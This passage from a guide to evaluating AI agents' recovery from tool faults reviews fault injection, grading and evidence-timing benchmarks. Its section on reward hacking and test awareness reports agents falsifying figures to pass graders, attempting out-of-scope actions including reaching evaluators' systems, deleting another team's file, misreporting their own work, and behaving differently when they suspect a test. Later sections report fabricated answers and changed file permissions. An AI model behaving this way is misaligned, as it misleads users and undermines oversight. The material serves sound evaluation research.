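If the harness re-sends failed calls, its log will contain calls that the model never requested. The evaluator can subtract the recoveries these calls produced from the agent's total, or repeat the runs with retries switched off. Duan and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Xiao and colleagues, which isolates the effect of refreshing the agent's observation by comparing runs with and without the refresh.

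A harness can also make an agent look worse than it is. In the hardware-fault study, AgentDojo treated a token storm as a turn without progress and ended the run. The agents had no further turn in which to recover, so the recovery rate of zero reflects a rule of the test.

The evaluator should also check the prompt. If the test prompt includes an instruction to compare every fare with the payment page, a corrected fare shows that the booking agent can follow that instruction. This is enough if the live prompt will include the same instruction. Otherwise, the evaluator should remove the instruction from the test prompt and count how often the agent still compares fares with the payment page.

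### Satisfying the grader without repairing the task

In reward hacking, an agent satisfies a task's checks while defeating the task's purpose. Suppose a grader checks that the fare in the booking agent's final plan is under $250. The agent finds that the true fare is $340, pays it, and leaves $210 in the plan. The grader records a success, but a check against the payment record would show that the fare was over the limit.

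Such conduct is common enough to take seriously. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that, during cybersecurity tasks, every model tested attempted actions that were outside the task's scope or against its rules. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

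In one of AISI's cases, a configuration mistake made a task impossible, and the model kept looking for a way to complete it until it tried to reach AISI's own evaluation systems from outside. The run triggered a security alert, but an evaluator who rewards persistence after a fault would score it well up to that point.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The rates below are averages across the scenarios.

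| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the ranking mean little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be noise. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. A check that measured only free space would count the problem as solved.

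Subtracting these rates from an agent's recovery score would not correct it, because the opportunities to cheat will differ from test to test. An agent's surroundings also affect how often it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. If agents share notes or a memory, one false repair could lead to many others.

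Asking the agent does not reliably detect any of this. AISI found that models described their attempts as wrong less than half the time and often did not reason about them in their chain of thought. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) at first took some flagged runs for grader mistakes because of what the model had written about them, but then looked more closely and found that the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

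The evaluator therefore needs a second check that measures what the user wanted and that the agent cannot see or alter. Another option is to build a known shortcut into the task and record whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for coding and command-line tasks, so that software can identify the cheating.

### Care prompted by signs of a test

Planted faults can look artificial. An agent has reason to suspect a test if a price tool fails on the first call of every task, on a website for an airline that doesn't exist. If the agent then checks its work more carefully than it would in live use, its recovery depends partly on a cue that will be missing after deployment.

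Models can often tell tests from real use when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and records of real use, and asked where each came from. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model scored highest among the models tested from that company.

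The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when prompted. It does not measure whether they think about this unprompted or act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. A high detection score is therefore a reason to check whether recognition affects behaviour, but does not show that it does.

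The evidence on whether reasoning about being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which a model took more covert actions (actions it hid) when researchers removed such reasoning from its chain of thought, and fewer when they inserted it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the model, or if it is stronger for misconduct than for ordinary answers.

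The effect may be growing in the newest models. peralice added a sentence to the start of a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took the available shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. A 27-point drop from one sentence is large enough to take seriously, though peralice calls the work tentative and it covers only one environment, which was obviously a trap.

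Anthropic's own audits provide similar evidence. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema points out that the percentage doesn't measure whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

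None of these experiments measured how carefully agents handle broken tools. An evaluator can adapt peralice's method by adding the same kind of sentence to a random half of the runs and comparing how often the agent checks a suspicious fare. If the agent checks more often in that half, its care depends partly on believing it is being tested. If the rates are the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have recognised the test in both halves.

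Logs from live use avoid this difficulty. For example, a real airline's price service might return stale fares for an afternoon without anyone having planted the fault. The evaluator can then check how often the agent opened the payment page and acted on the difference in price. If it did so much less often than in a matched test where the evidence was equally easy to see, that would suggest the agent's care is partly a response to testing.

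## Injecting faults and grading the response

A trace can fit more than one explanation of an agent's behavior, so to tell them apart an evaluator has to change the evidence and run the agent again. Fault injection does this by planting a known fault in an ordinary task. Because the evaluator knows what went wrong and what the right answer was, grading is easier than for errors the agent makes on its own. But the agent may never encounter the planted fault, and an agent that fails may have been unable to do the task even without it, so the order of the steps matters.

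### The procedure

The evaluator first does several clean runs, in which no fault is injected. If the booking agent exceeds the traveller's limit in three clean runs out of ten, the same failure in a faulted run is weak evidence about recovery. Clean runs can also show what the test is measuring. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) had agents file incident reports in GitLab, a system for managing software projects, and required them to read certain files and verify their work. In one condition, GPT-4.1 produced the correct files and records in all 32 clean runs but passed only 17, because it skipped required steps in the other 15. Without the clean runs, an evaluator might have blamed failures like these on the faults.

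The next step is to choose where to inject the fault. *ReliabilityBench* randomly decides whether to inject one at each tool call. This imitates live use and suits an evaluator who wants an overall success rate, but it means that different agents face different faults. An agent built on the simple ReAct design recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and one built on Reflexion, which adds self-criticism, recovered from 35 of 52. Part of that gap may come from chance differences in the faults each agent faced.

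To explain a recovery, it is better to choose in advance where the fault will occur. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) does this in RetryRealistic, a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server. Each of its 30 tasks specifies a tool and sometimes a piece of text, and the fault affects the first call that matches. An agent that approaches the task differently may never make that call. ToolMaze, the benchmark introduced in *When Tools Fail*, avoids this problem by attaching the fault to a group of interchangeable tools, so that whichever one the agent calls first fails.

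The clean and faulted runs should also share the same history up to the fault. AgentCheck, a developer tool (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), records every tool response in a clean run. In the faulted run, it replays those responses but changes exactly one. Once the agent departs from its earlier path, its new calls go to the real tools.

Stored responses fix what the tools return, but the model's output can still vary between runs. Woo, Conde and Reviriego controlled both in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026). They took 30 points from six recorded sessions of a coding agent, planted three kinds of error at each, and compared the model's next action. Their software always chose the model's most probable output, so the same history always produced the same action, and any difference came from the change they had made. But live agents usually sample their output at random, so measuring how often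 one would take a given action still requires repeated runs.

A fault-injection test should change only one thing, and even the way the agent receives the error can matter. When an agent can't fix an error, it should stop and tell the user. In tests by Woo and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B did so 95% of the time when the error appeared as an ordinary tool result. The rate fell to 2% when they deleted the failed call from the history and added a note to the user's earlier message, describing the error and advising the model to tell the user. It was 100% when they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it. Injected errors should therefore arrive in exactly the format the live harness uses.

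After the run, the evaluator has to confirm that the fault took effect. In 118 of RetryRealistic's 2,100 faulted runs, the agent never made the targeted call. One fault was meant to return incomplete data, but in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered, it left the response unchanged, for example because the result had only one row. Saving both the original response and the one the agent received makes such cases easy to find.

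The last step is to grade the result against an answer fixed in advance. *ReliabilityBench* checks the final state of the system, such as whether a reservation is confirmed and in the right passenger's name. This is safer than trusting the agent's own report, but it can miss adoption, in which the agent treats a faulty value as true in a message or an action. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, planted faults modelled on production incidents and followed the wrong values through each run. The values spread to later steps in about a fifth of the runs where this could be traced, and about two thirds of those runs still passed. Searching the agent's later calls and final answer for the faulty value would catch many of these cases.

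### Comparison runs

An agent could do well in faulted runs by treating anything unusual as an error. To rule this out, the evaluator needs more than a clean run for comparison. For the booking agent with a limit of $250, the set might look like this:

| Run | What the price tool returns | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Today's fare of $340 | Look for a cheaper flight |
| Faulted | Yesterday's fare of $210, with its old update time | Reject the fare and find the current one |
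| Harmless change | Today's fare of $340, with the fields in a new order | Look for a cheaper flight |
| Different fault in the same place | "Service unavailable" | Wait and call again |

The test includes a harmless change because agents react to differences that should not matter. *ReliabilityBench* reworded its tasks with synonyms, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections, none of which altered the correct final state. The success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, still fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. If an injected fault lowers success by nine points, a harmless change in the same place might have done the same.

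Injecting different faults at the same point shows which feature of a fault the agent responds to. Kaynar and colleagues did this with 27 tasks, varying what the tool returned while keeping the tool, the point of injection and the persistence of the fault constant. Agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 35.2% of runs when they received incomplete data, 19.8% when the result was valid but empty, and 16.0% when the tool refused access. Only the returned content differed, so it must have caused the difference. The size of the effect depended on the model. DeepSeek-V4 gave such answers in 25% of runs with incomplete data and in none with a refusal, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 37% and 33%.

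### Why the right response changes with the fault

Woo and colleagues sort tool errors by how the agent should respond. It should repeat the same request after a dropped connection, correct the request after an error about an empty field, and tell the user when access is refused. Some errors, such as a missing file, are ambiguous because the right response depends on the context. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) uses the term "recovery-mismatch problem" for a response that does not fit the cause of the error.

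A test that mixes faults can expose an agent that always retries, and a simple measure is

retry rate on transient faults − retry rate on persistent faults.

An agent that retries after 95% of both transient and persistent faults scores zero, while one that retries after 90% of transient faults and 10% of persistent ones scores 80 points. If the error message doesn't show how long the fault will last, one retry is a reasonable way to find out, so the evaluator should count only retries after the first.

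Mazumder and Lia tested what retrying can fix. They took the weakest of their five agents, which used Llama 3.3 70B, and added a wrapper that re-sends failed calls. Passes on timeouts rose from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10, but passes on stale data went from 4 to 3. The wrapper is part of the harness, so the additional passes on timeouts should not be credited to the model.

Passes on refused access also rose from 3 to 10, even though retrying should not get past a real refusal. This is probably because AgentCheck alters only one response, so the second call went through. An evaluator who wants a persistent fault has to specify what every later call returns.

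Retrying can also do harm when a connection drops after the action has gone through. A second payment request might charge the traveller twice. In crash and replay trials, *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) found repeated actions in 117 of 200 cases with simple set-ups and in none with full safeguards.

When an agent has no permitted way to complete a task, the correct response is to stop and report the problem. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks in which the data service refused access. Running on Qwen3-32B, the agent reported the problem in only half of its runs, and in half it wrote a results file whose contents it must have invented. After the researchers added an automatic note advising the agent to tell the user, it reported the problem every time and wrote no such file.

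Benchmarks sometimes differ in which recovery routes they permit. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions of a file they had been unable to read, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Mazumder and Lia instead require an agent to report a refusal rather than work around it. If the operator restricted the file on purpose, Kaynar and colleagues' benchmark rewards breaking the rules. Before running anything, the evaluator should therefore write down what the agent may do.

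### ToolMaze and recovery given exposure

ToolMaze has 400 tasks, each with a clean version and four faulted versions. Faults are either explicit or silent and either transient or persistent, with one faulted version for each combination. (*When Tools Fail* calls silent faults "implicit" and persistent faults "permanent".) The percentages below are average recovery rates for nine models, all of which were warned about tool failures in the prompt.

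| | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | An error such as "service temporarily unavailable". The agent should retry. 81.4% | An error such as "tool permanently removed". The agent should use another tool, or stop and report. 38.1% |
| Silent | An impossible value on the first call only. The agent should retry. 27.7% | An impossible value on every call. The agent should use another tool, or stop and report. 17.6% |

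The recovery rate counts only runs in which the agent met the fault:

recovery rate = runs where the agent met the fault and recovered ÷ runs where it met the fault.

Suppose an agent encounters the fault in 80 of 100 runs, and recovers and completes the task in 40 of them. It also completes the task in 15 of the 20 runs where the fault never appeared. Its success rate is 55%, but its recovery rate is 50%. The recovery rate is the better measure of recovery because it excludes the 15 successes that required none. It can still overstate how well an agent recovers if the agent gives up early on hard tasks and so encounters the fault only on easy ones. Reporting the number of runs in which the fault appeared alongside the rate helps to reveal this.

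ToolMaze can count a run as a success even when the user didn't get what they asked for. A quarter of the tasks offer only one chain of tools. If one of those tools fails permanently, the agent succeeds by stopping and explaining why.

The silent faults are also fairly easy to spot. The researchers required each one to be detectable by common sense or basic logic alone, such as a negative price or a confirmed booking with no booking number. A day-old fare would not meet that standard. Recovery from subtler faults could well be worse than the bottom row shows.

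Recovery also improved more slowly with model size than performance on clean tasks did. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 more points of success on clean tasks but only 4.9 more points of recovery, though this is too small a sample to establish a law.

### Detection or ability

An agent that fails under a silent fault may not have noticed the fault, or may have noticed it and not known what to do. ToolMaze helps to separate these explanations because calling the tool again fixes both its explicit and its silent transient faults. With the standard prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 59.75% of tasks when the transient fault was explicit and 6.75% when it was silent. The model could evidently retry, but when the fault was silent it usually didn't notice that it needed to.

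Adding the warning to the prompt raised success under silent transient faults from 6.75% to 43.25%, but under explicit transient faults only from 59.75% to 65.25%. The gap between the two shrank from 53 percentage points to 22, so much of the original gap arose because agents failed to check values, not because they couldn't recognise bad ones. An operator whose live prompt has no such warning should expect a success rate under silent faults closer to 6.75%.

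Besides the warning, however, the prompt told the agent to consider whether values were present and sensible, mentioned that other combinations of tools might work, and told it to stop and report if a step proved impossible. The advice to stop seems to have had a large effect of its own. On tasks with only one chain of tools, Gemini's success under explicit persistent faults rose from 9% to 60%. Those faults came with an error message, so better detection probably doesn't explain the increase.

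Silent transient faults on the same single-chain tasks provide clearer evidence about detection, because a retry is enough and the agent has no other route to find and no reason to stop. With the warning, success on these tasks rose from 2% to 41%. The warning may have made the model better at noticing faults, or just more likely to repeat calls. ToolMaze cannot distinguish between these explanations because it used the warning only in faulted tasks. An evaluator could do so by adding the warning to clean runs and counting how often the agent rejects good data.

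The same prompt did much less for some other models. Under silent transient faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 5.75% to 27.75%, and MiniMax-M2.7 went from 9.50% to 9.25%. None of these is its developer's latest model, so the comparison is more useful for its method than as a guide to current performance.

### Whether an added warning restores recovery

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested a notice that reaches the agent when a fault occurs, unlike a prompt, which gives a general warning at the start. Their software learns from clean runs what each tool's results normally look like, for instance that a price is always positive. When a result breaks the pattern, the software leaves it in place and attaches a notice that describes what is wrong and lists other tools that could help. The agent can ignore the notice.

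The experiment used 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with silent faults. Across four models, the notice raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1%. Both conditions already included ToolMaze's general warning, so this gain was on top of any effect from that warning.

The researchers then varied the notice on 57 other tasks with two models. When they removed the list of tools, the agents did no better than with no notice. Restoring the list added 11.4 points. Stating exactly what was wrong made no detectable difference compared with a generic caution, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

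A difference in tasks can explain why this seems to conflict with the Gemini result, where better detection made a large difference. Panthi and Abdelfattah drew their tasks from ToolMaze's two most complex levels, where recovery can require a new sequence of tools. Noticing the fault is the main difficulty on a single chain, but on a complex task, an agent that knows a value is wrong may still be unable to find a way around it.

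Notices can also appear when nothing is wrong. In 114 clean comparisons, the agents completed 74 tasks with the monitor and 74 without it, but five tasks succeeded only with the monitor and five others only without it.

Any message sent partway through a run can also affect the result by giving the agent another turn and a hint that its work is unfinished. Gupta controlled for this by comparing recovery advice with a neutral reminder that invited the agent to take one more turn, and he checked that the messages reached the model. Compared with the reminder, the advice changed success by −8.33 points for GPT-4o mini, 0.00 for GPT-4.1 mini and +1.06 for GPT-4.1. In a separate experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model, the change was −7.91 points.

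For GPT-4o mini, the reminder worked and the advice failed in 20 cases, all of which involved rate limits that would have cleared within seconds. Given the advice, the agent made no further tool calls and reported the task as incomplete. The advice told it to do this if any required step remained blocked, which may have made it give up too soon. Without the neutral reminder for comparison, improvements that came from the extra turn could have been mistaken for effects of the advice.

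The faults also have to match between conditions. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) keeps the same schedule of faults with and without its hints. Using the same faults each time, an evaluator can run the agent with its live prompt, then with a warning, then with a warning and a list of alternatives. If success improves with the warning alone, that suggests the agent could detect the fault but wasn't checking. If it improves only when the list is added, the agent probably had trouble finding another route.

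### Correct, fabricated and honest failure

Pass-or-fail grading gives the same grade to an agent that admits it could not get the data and one that makes up an answer. The operator can act on the admission, but may not discover that an answer was made up until it has done damage. Kaynar and colleagues therefore used three grades. An answer is correct if it matches the ground truth, including when the agent found a valid workaround. It is fabricated if it asserts a wrong or unsupported value, and an honest failure otherwise.

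Their 2,100 faulted runs covered nine kinds of fault and four models:

| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 were correct about equally often, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated more than three times as often. The "honest failure" category includes runs that produced no answer at all. These would be worth counting separately, because an agent that ran out of steps hasn't shown honesty.

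The kind of fault mattered more than the model. Agents fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs with the incomplete-data fault. In one of these runs, the agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. When the operating system denied permission to read a file, agents fabricated answers in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%.

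The 38.3% fabrication rate (124 of 324 runs) may be an underestimate, because the fault altered the data in only 223 runs. If all the fabricated answers came from those runs, the rate among them would be 56%.

Instructing the models never to fabricate a value lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but when the data was incomplete, the rate rose from 38% to 40%. An agent that hasn't detected the missing rows has no reason to apply the instruction. Removing the models' written reasoning barely changed the share of correct answers but raised the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 25.6%.

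Kaynar and colleagues also asked whether agents fabricate because repeated failures make them give up on recovering. Under persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, while those that retried three or more times fabricated in 7.0% and failed honestly in 82.2%. This is evidence against that explanation, and the researchers conclude that agents usually fabricate because they accept bad data when they first encounter it.

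The kind of fault could explain most of the link between retrying and honesty, so the link doesn't show that retrying makes agents honest. Incomplete data arrives without an error message, so the agent sees no failed call to retry, and nearly all runs with this fault fall into the low-retry group. These runs also have the highest rate of fabrication. Among runs where access was refused, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. The agent repeated the faulted call more than once in only 55 of the 609 runs with incomplete or malformed data, too few to show whether doing so helps.

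### Who does the grading

RetryRealistic's grades come from a language model that compares each answer with the ground truth. To check how far such judges can be trusted, Kaynar and colleagues had two models grade the same 216 runs in two ways. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The judges agreed on which of the three outcomes applied in 94% of runs, for a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed less often on the type of behaviour, such as a retry loop or drift from the goal, with the same label in 67% of runs and a kappa of 0.58.

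This is awkward for anyone interested in an agent's reasons, because the behaviour types bear more directly on those reasons. The categories may be part of the problem. Mazumder and Lia used a simpler set, in which the agent recovered, stopped safely, passed the fault on or broke down. Their judge's kappa was 0.87 with one human annotator and 0.75 with the other. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since two judges can make the same mistake. Both judges in the RetryRealistic comparison came from the same company.

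AgentCheck reduces its dependence on judges by applying fixed rules first and treating the judge's labels as secondary. Software can also settle many questions about behaviour, such as whether the booking agent repeated the same call, whether it opened the payment page, and whether it did so before paying. But software can't determine from the outcome alone whether the agent had a fair chance to notice the fault. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and outcome even though only one gave the agent timely information that contradicted the faulty value.

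## Checking what evidence the agent had before it acted

When an agent passes on a faulty value, it may have overlooked a visible sign that the value was wrong, never looked for one, or had no way to find out. If it had no way to find out, the run provides almost no evidence about the agent's reasons, because any agent that trusted its tools would have made the same mistake.

In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, an agent computed a sales total from half the rows. That total would mislead a user in all three cases. To learn whether the agent responds to evidence, an evaluator also has to know whether anything the agent had read, or could have read, showed that rows were missing. Counterevidence is information that is visible to the agent and is enough to show that a faulty value is wrong.

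### A flight change that never happened

In an example from *SSCBench*, a user asks an airline's agent to change a reservation. The agent sends the update and the tool returns "status: success", but the evaluator has blocked the update. If the agent looks up the reservation afterwards, it will find the old flight.

Two runs of this task contain the same false claim. In Run A, the agent relies on a success message it has no visible reason to doubt, tells the user that it has changed the flight, and only then looks up the reservation. In Run B, the agent looks up the reservation first, receives the unchanged record, and then makes the same claim. A count of false claims treats the two runs alike, even though only the agent in Run B contradicted a record it had just read.

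To tell such runs apart, the researchers locate four times in each trace:

| Time | What happens | In the flight change |
|---|---|---|
| T_F, delivery of the fault | The faulty information reaches the agent. | The tool returns "status: success". |
| T_E, arrival of counterevidence | The agent has received everything needed to refute the fault. | The unchanged reservation appears in the trace. |
| T_S, first use | The agent first says or does something that depends on the affected fact, rightly or wrongly. | The agent first tells the user something about the result of the change. |
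| T_U, first faulty reliance | The agent first treats the faulty version as true. | The agent tells the user that it has changed the flight. |

T_E comes after T_S in Run A and before it in Run B. Checking the reservation by looking it up doesn't count as a use.

First use and first faulty reliance can happen at different times. For example, an agent that says "the system reports success, but I'll confirm that" uses the fact without relying on it. The researchers sort runs by first use because it also occurs in runs where the agent never adopts the fault, which lets them compare those runs with the ones where it does. The distinction rarely mattered in practice, and the two times coincided in all 101 runs where an agent adopted a suppressed update.

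### What counts as counterevidence

An agent can read something related to a fault without receiving a reason to reject the fault. *SSCBench* therefore requires an observation to meet all five of its conditions. The examples of failure below are hypothetical.

| Condition | Requirement | An observation that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The source is at least as authoritative as the one that carried the fault. | The user guesses that the change didn't go through. |
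| Entity | It concerns the same person, order or reservation. | Another passenger's reservation is unchanged. |
| Scope | It concerns the same state or request. | The agent read the reservation before it asked for the change. |
| Independence | The fault has not altered it to agree with the false value. | A log repeats the false success message. |
| Sufficiency | Together with what the agent already knows about the task and its tools, it contradicts the false value. | The record shows the passenger's name but no flight. |

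Evaluators most easily misjudge whether the evidence was sufficient, because they know things the agent does not. A price last updated yesterday is evidence of a stale fare only if the agent can tell today's date. In one of the benchmark's shop tasks, the fault replaces an option on an ordered item, such as its colour. The product record lists the valid variants, but the agent can't use that list to show that the option is false until it can tell which variant the customer ordered.

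Reading a record again can also mislead. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes "delayed visibility", in which an update succeeds but a check immediately afterwards still returns the old state. In that case, an agent that saw the old flight but trusted the success message would be right. Before using a suppressed update as a fault, an evaluator should confirm, in runs without injected faults, that a look-up immediately after an update returns the new state.

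### Whether the agent could have known

*SSCBench* includes a fault only if the researchers can show a sequence of permitted steps that would reveal evidence against it before the agent first uses it. Every step has to rely on tools and information the agent has. This establishes that the agent had a chance to find the evidence, but the researchers have to check each run's trace to see whether it took that chance.

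The benchmark has 120 admitted cases, 30 for each of four kinds of fault, in simulated airline and shop customer service. Five models working in the same harness produced 1,191 faulted runs. Each model faced a fault only in tasks it had already solved without one. The main results use one run per model and case:

| Fault | Where the agent can find counterevidence | Runs that adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|
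| The return date of a trip moves earlier | The outbound flight, in the same message | 149 of 149 |
| The type of payment changes | The payment identifier, in the same message | 89 of 150 |
| An ordered item has the wrong option | The product record, once the agent can match it to the item | 47 of 58 |
| The tool reports an update that it did not make | A later look-up of the reservation | 101 of 141 |

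In the return-date runs, the agents had the evidence from the start. The message with the false return date also contained the outbound flight, which was later than that date. To notice the problem, an agent had to compare two dates in one record, and in 149 runs none did so in time. An agent that has received counterevidence may therefore not have registered it.

These rates depend heavily on the choice of faults, as the range from 59% to 100% suggests. They also depend on judgments about which cases to include. Of the 25 item-option runs with counterevidence before first use, 15 showed adoption, but a stricter inclusion rule left only 13 such runs, six of them with adoption. The method applies only where an authoritative record can refute the fault.

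### When the evidence arrived

Suppressed updates are especially useful for studying an agent's reasons because the agent has to decide to look. The counts for the 141 runs are:

| Counterevidence arrived | Runs | Adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 |
| After first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents adopted the fault in 101 runs, but only 17 of those are evidence that an agent relied on a fault despite having received information that refuted it. In 27, that information came too late to prevent the mistake, and in 57 the agent never obtained it.

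*DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark that adds one false summary to a collection of truthful documents, offers a formula that separates failing to find evidence from failing to use it:

false-answer rate = (1 − r) × δ₀ + r × δ₁.

Here r is the share of runs in which the agent obtains a refutation before it answers, δ₀ is the false-answer rate in runs without one, and δ₁ is the rate in runs with one. The same arithmetic works for suppressed updates if adoption takes the place of a false answer. Then r is 57/141 (40%), δ₀ is 100% and δ₁ is 17/57 (30%), so

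0.60 × 100% + 0.40 × 30% = 72%,

which is the overall adoption rate. Of those 72 points, 60 come from runs in which the agent didn't look in time.

The five models had different weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Luna had the counterevidence before first use in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault once. DeepSeek Flash had it in 25 of 30, but the published counts imply that it still adopted the fault in just over half of those 25. Claude Sonnet 5 had it in only one of 27 runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in none of 30. Both adopted the fault in all or nearly all of their runs. Despite these high adoption rates, the runs can't show whether Sonnet 5 and V4 Pro ignore evidence, because the two models so rarely had any. The runs do show that both tended to accept a success message without checking it.

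The researchers warn that comparisons between the three groups are only descriptive, because the agents determined when the evidence arrived. The table therefore doesn't establish that early evidence cuts adoption from 100% to 30%. GPT-5.6 Luna alone accounts for 29 of the 57 runs with early evidence, and a model that checks its work may also be more careful in other ways.

The timing can change between runs of the same model on the same case. Of 89 combinations of model and case that were run more than once, 11 changed groups between runs, so an evaluator has to classify each run separately.

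### Evidence that agents had and did not use

Agents also ignore counterevidence in failures that nobody planted. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the trace contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in seven runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. In one case, a verification agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

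A language model made these annotations, and no check of its agreement with human annotators is available. The sample also contains only failed runs, so it cannot show how often counterevidence leads agents to recover successfully.

Sometimes an agent notices a conflict and still passes on the wrong value. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the results that 14 models received from web searches, other agents and a code-running tool. They read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models had adopted a wrong calculation. One model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of these runs and contained the correct value in 73.0%. For the other model, the figures were 96.0% and 64.2%. Across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a wrong value included a warning to the user.

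*SSCBench* counts only information from an outside source as counterevidence, so a correct value that the model worked out for itself doesn't qualify. An evaluator who applied that definition mechanically would record "no evidence" for some runs in which the model had written down the right answer. Correct answers that the model wrote down without an outside source are therefore worth recording separately.

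Successful runs need the same audit, since an agent can make the right change without checking that it was right. For example, an agent that cancels a booking without checking whether the fare allows it will pass if the fare happens to allow it. *PolicyGuide* (2026) looked at customer-service runs that passed their tests and counted the record changes the agent made without a look-up that policy required. For the baseline agent, these made up 25.4% of changes in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks.

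### Changing the evidence and running the task again

The order of events in a trace shows what evidence could have influenced the agent. *SSCBench* includes two checks of whether that evidence actually influenced it. Each check changes one feature of the task and reruns it.

In one experiment, the researchers changed the authoritative record to match the fault, so checking it would no longer reveal a problem. The agents then adopted the fault in every run, up from 47 of 56 for suppressed updates and 22 of 25 for wrong item options. An agent that distrusted success messages in general would have kept rejecting them, so this is good evidence that the earlier refusals depended on the contradiction between the message and the record. However, there were only nine refusals for suppressed updates and three for wrong item options.

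In the other check, the researchers removed an interface cue that prompted agents to look up the reservation again. Out of 115 runs, the number with a look-up fell from 61 to 18, and the number with counterevidence before first use fell from 54 to zero. Adoption of the fault rose from 76 runs to all 115, so the 39 runs that had avoided it depended on the cue. If the live system has no such cue, the original score overstates how well these agents will do there.

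In this second result, the cue that led agents to the evidence may also have made them more suspicious of what they were prompted to check. The researchers therefore don't claim to have isolated the arrival of counterevidence as the cause of the change.

An evaluator can test what a single recovery depended on by removing evidence and replaying the run. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this with agents that search documents. It deletes one of the ten documents that a search returned, keeps everything before that step identical, and replays the run from there. If the booking agent discarded the stale fare of $210 after finding the true fare of $340 on the payment page, the evaluator could restart the run just before that page loads and remove the $340 fare from it. If the agent still discards the $210 fare, its correction didn't depend on that page alone. Each version needs to be run several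 times.

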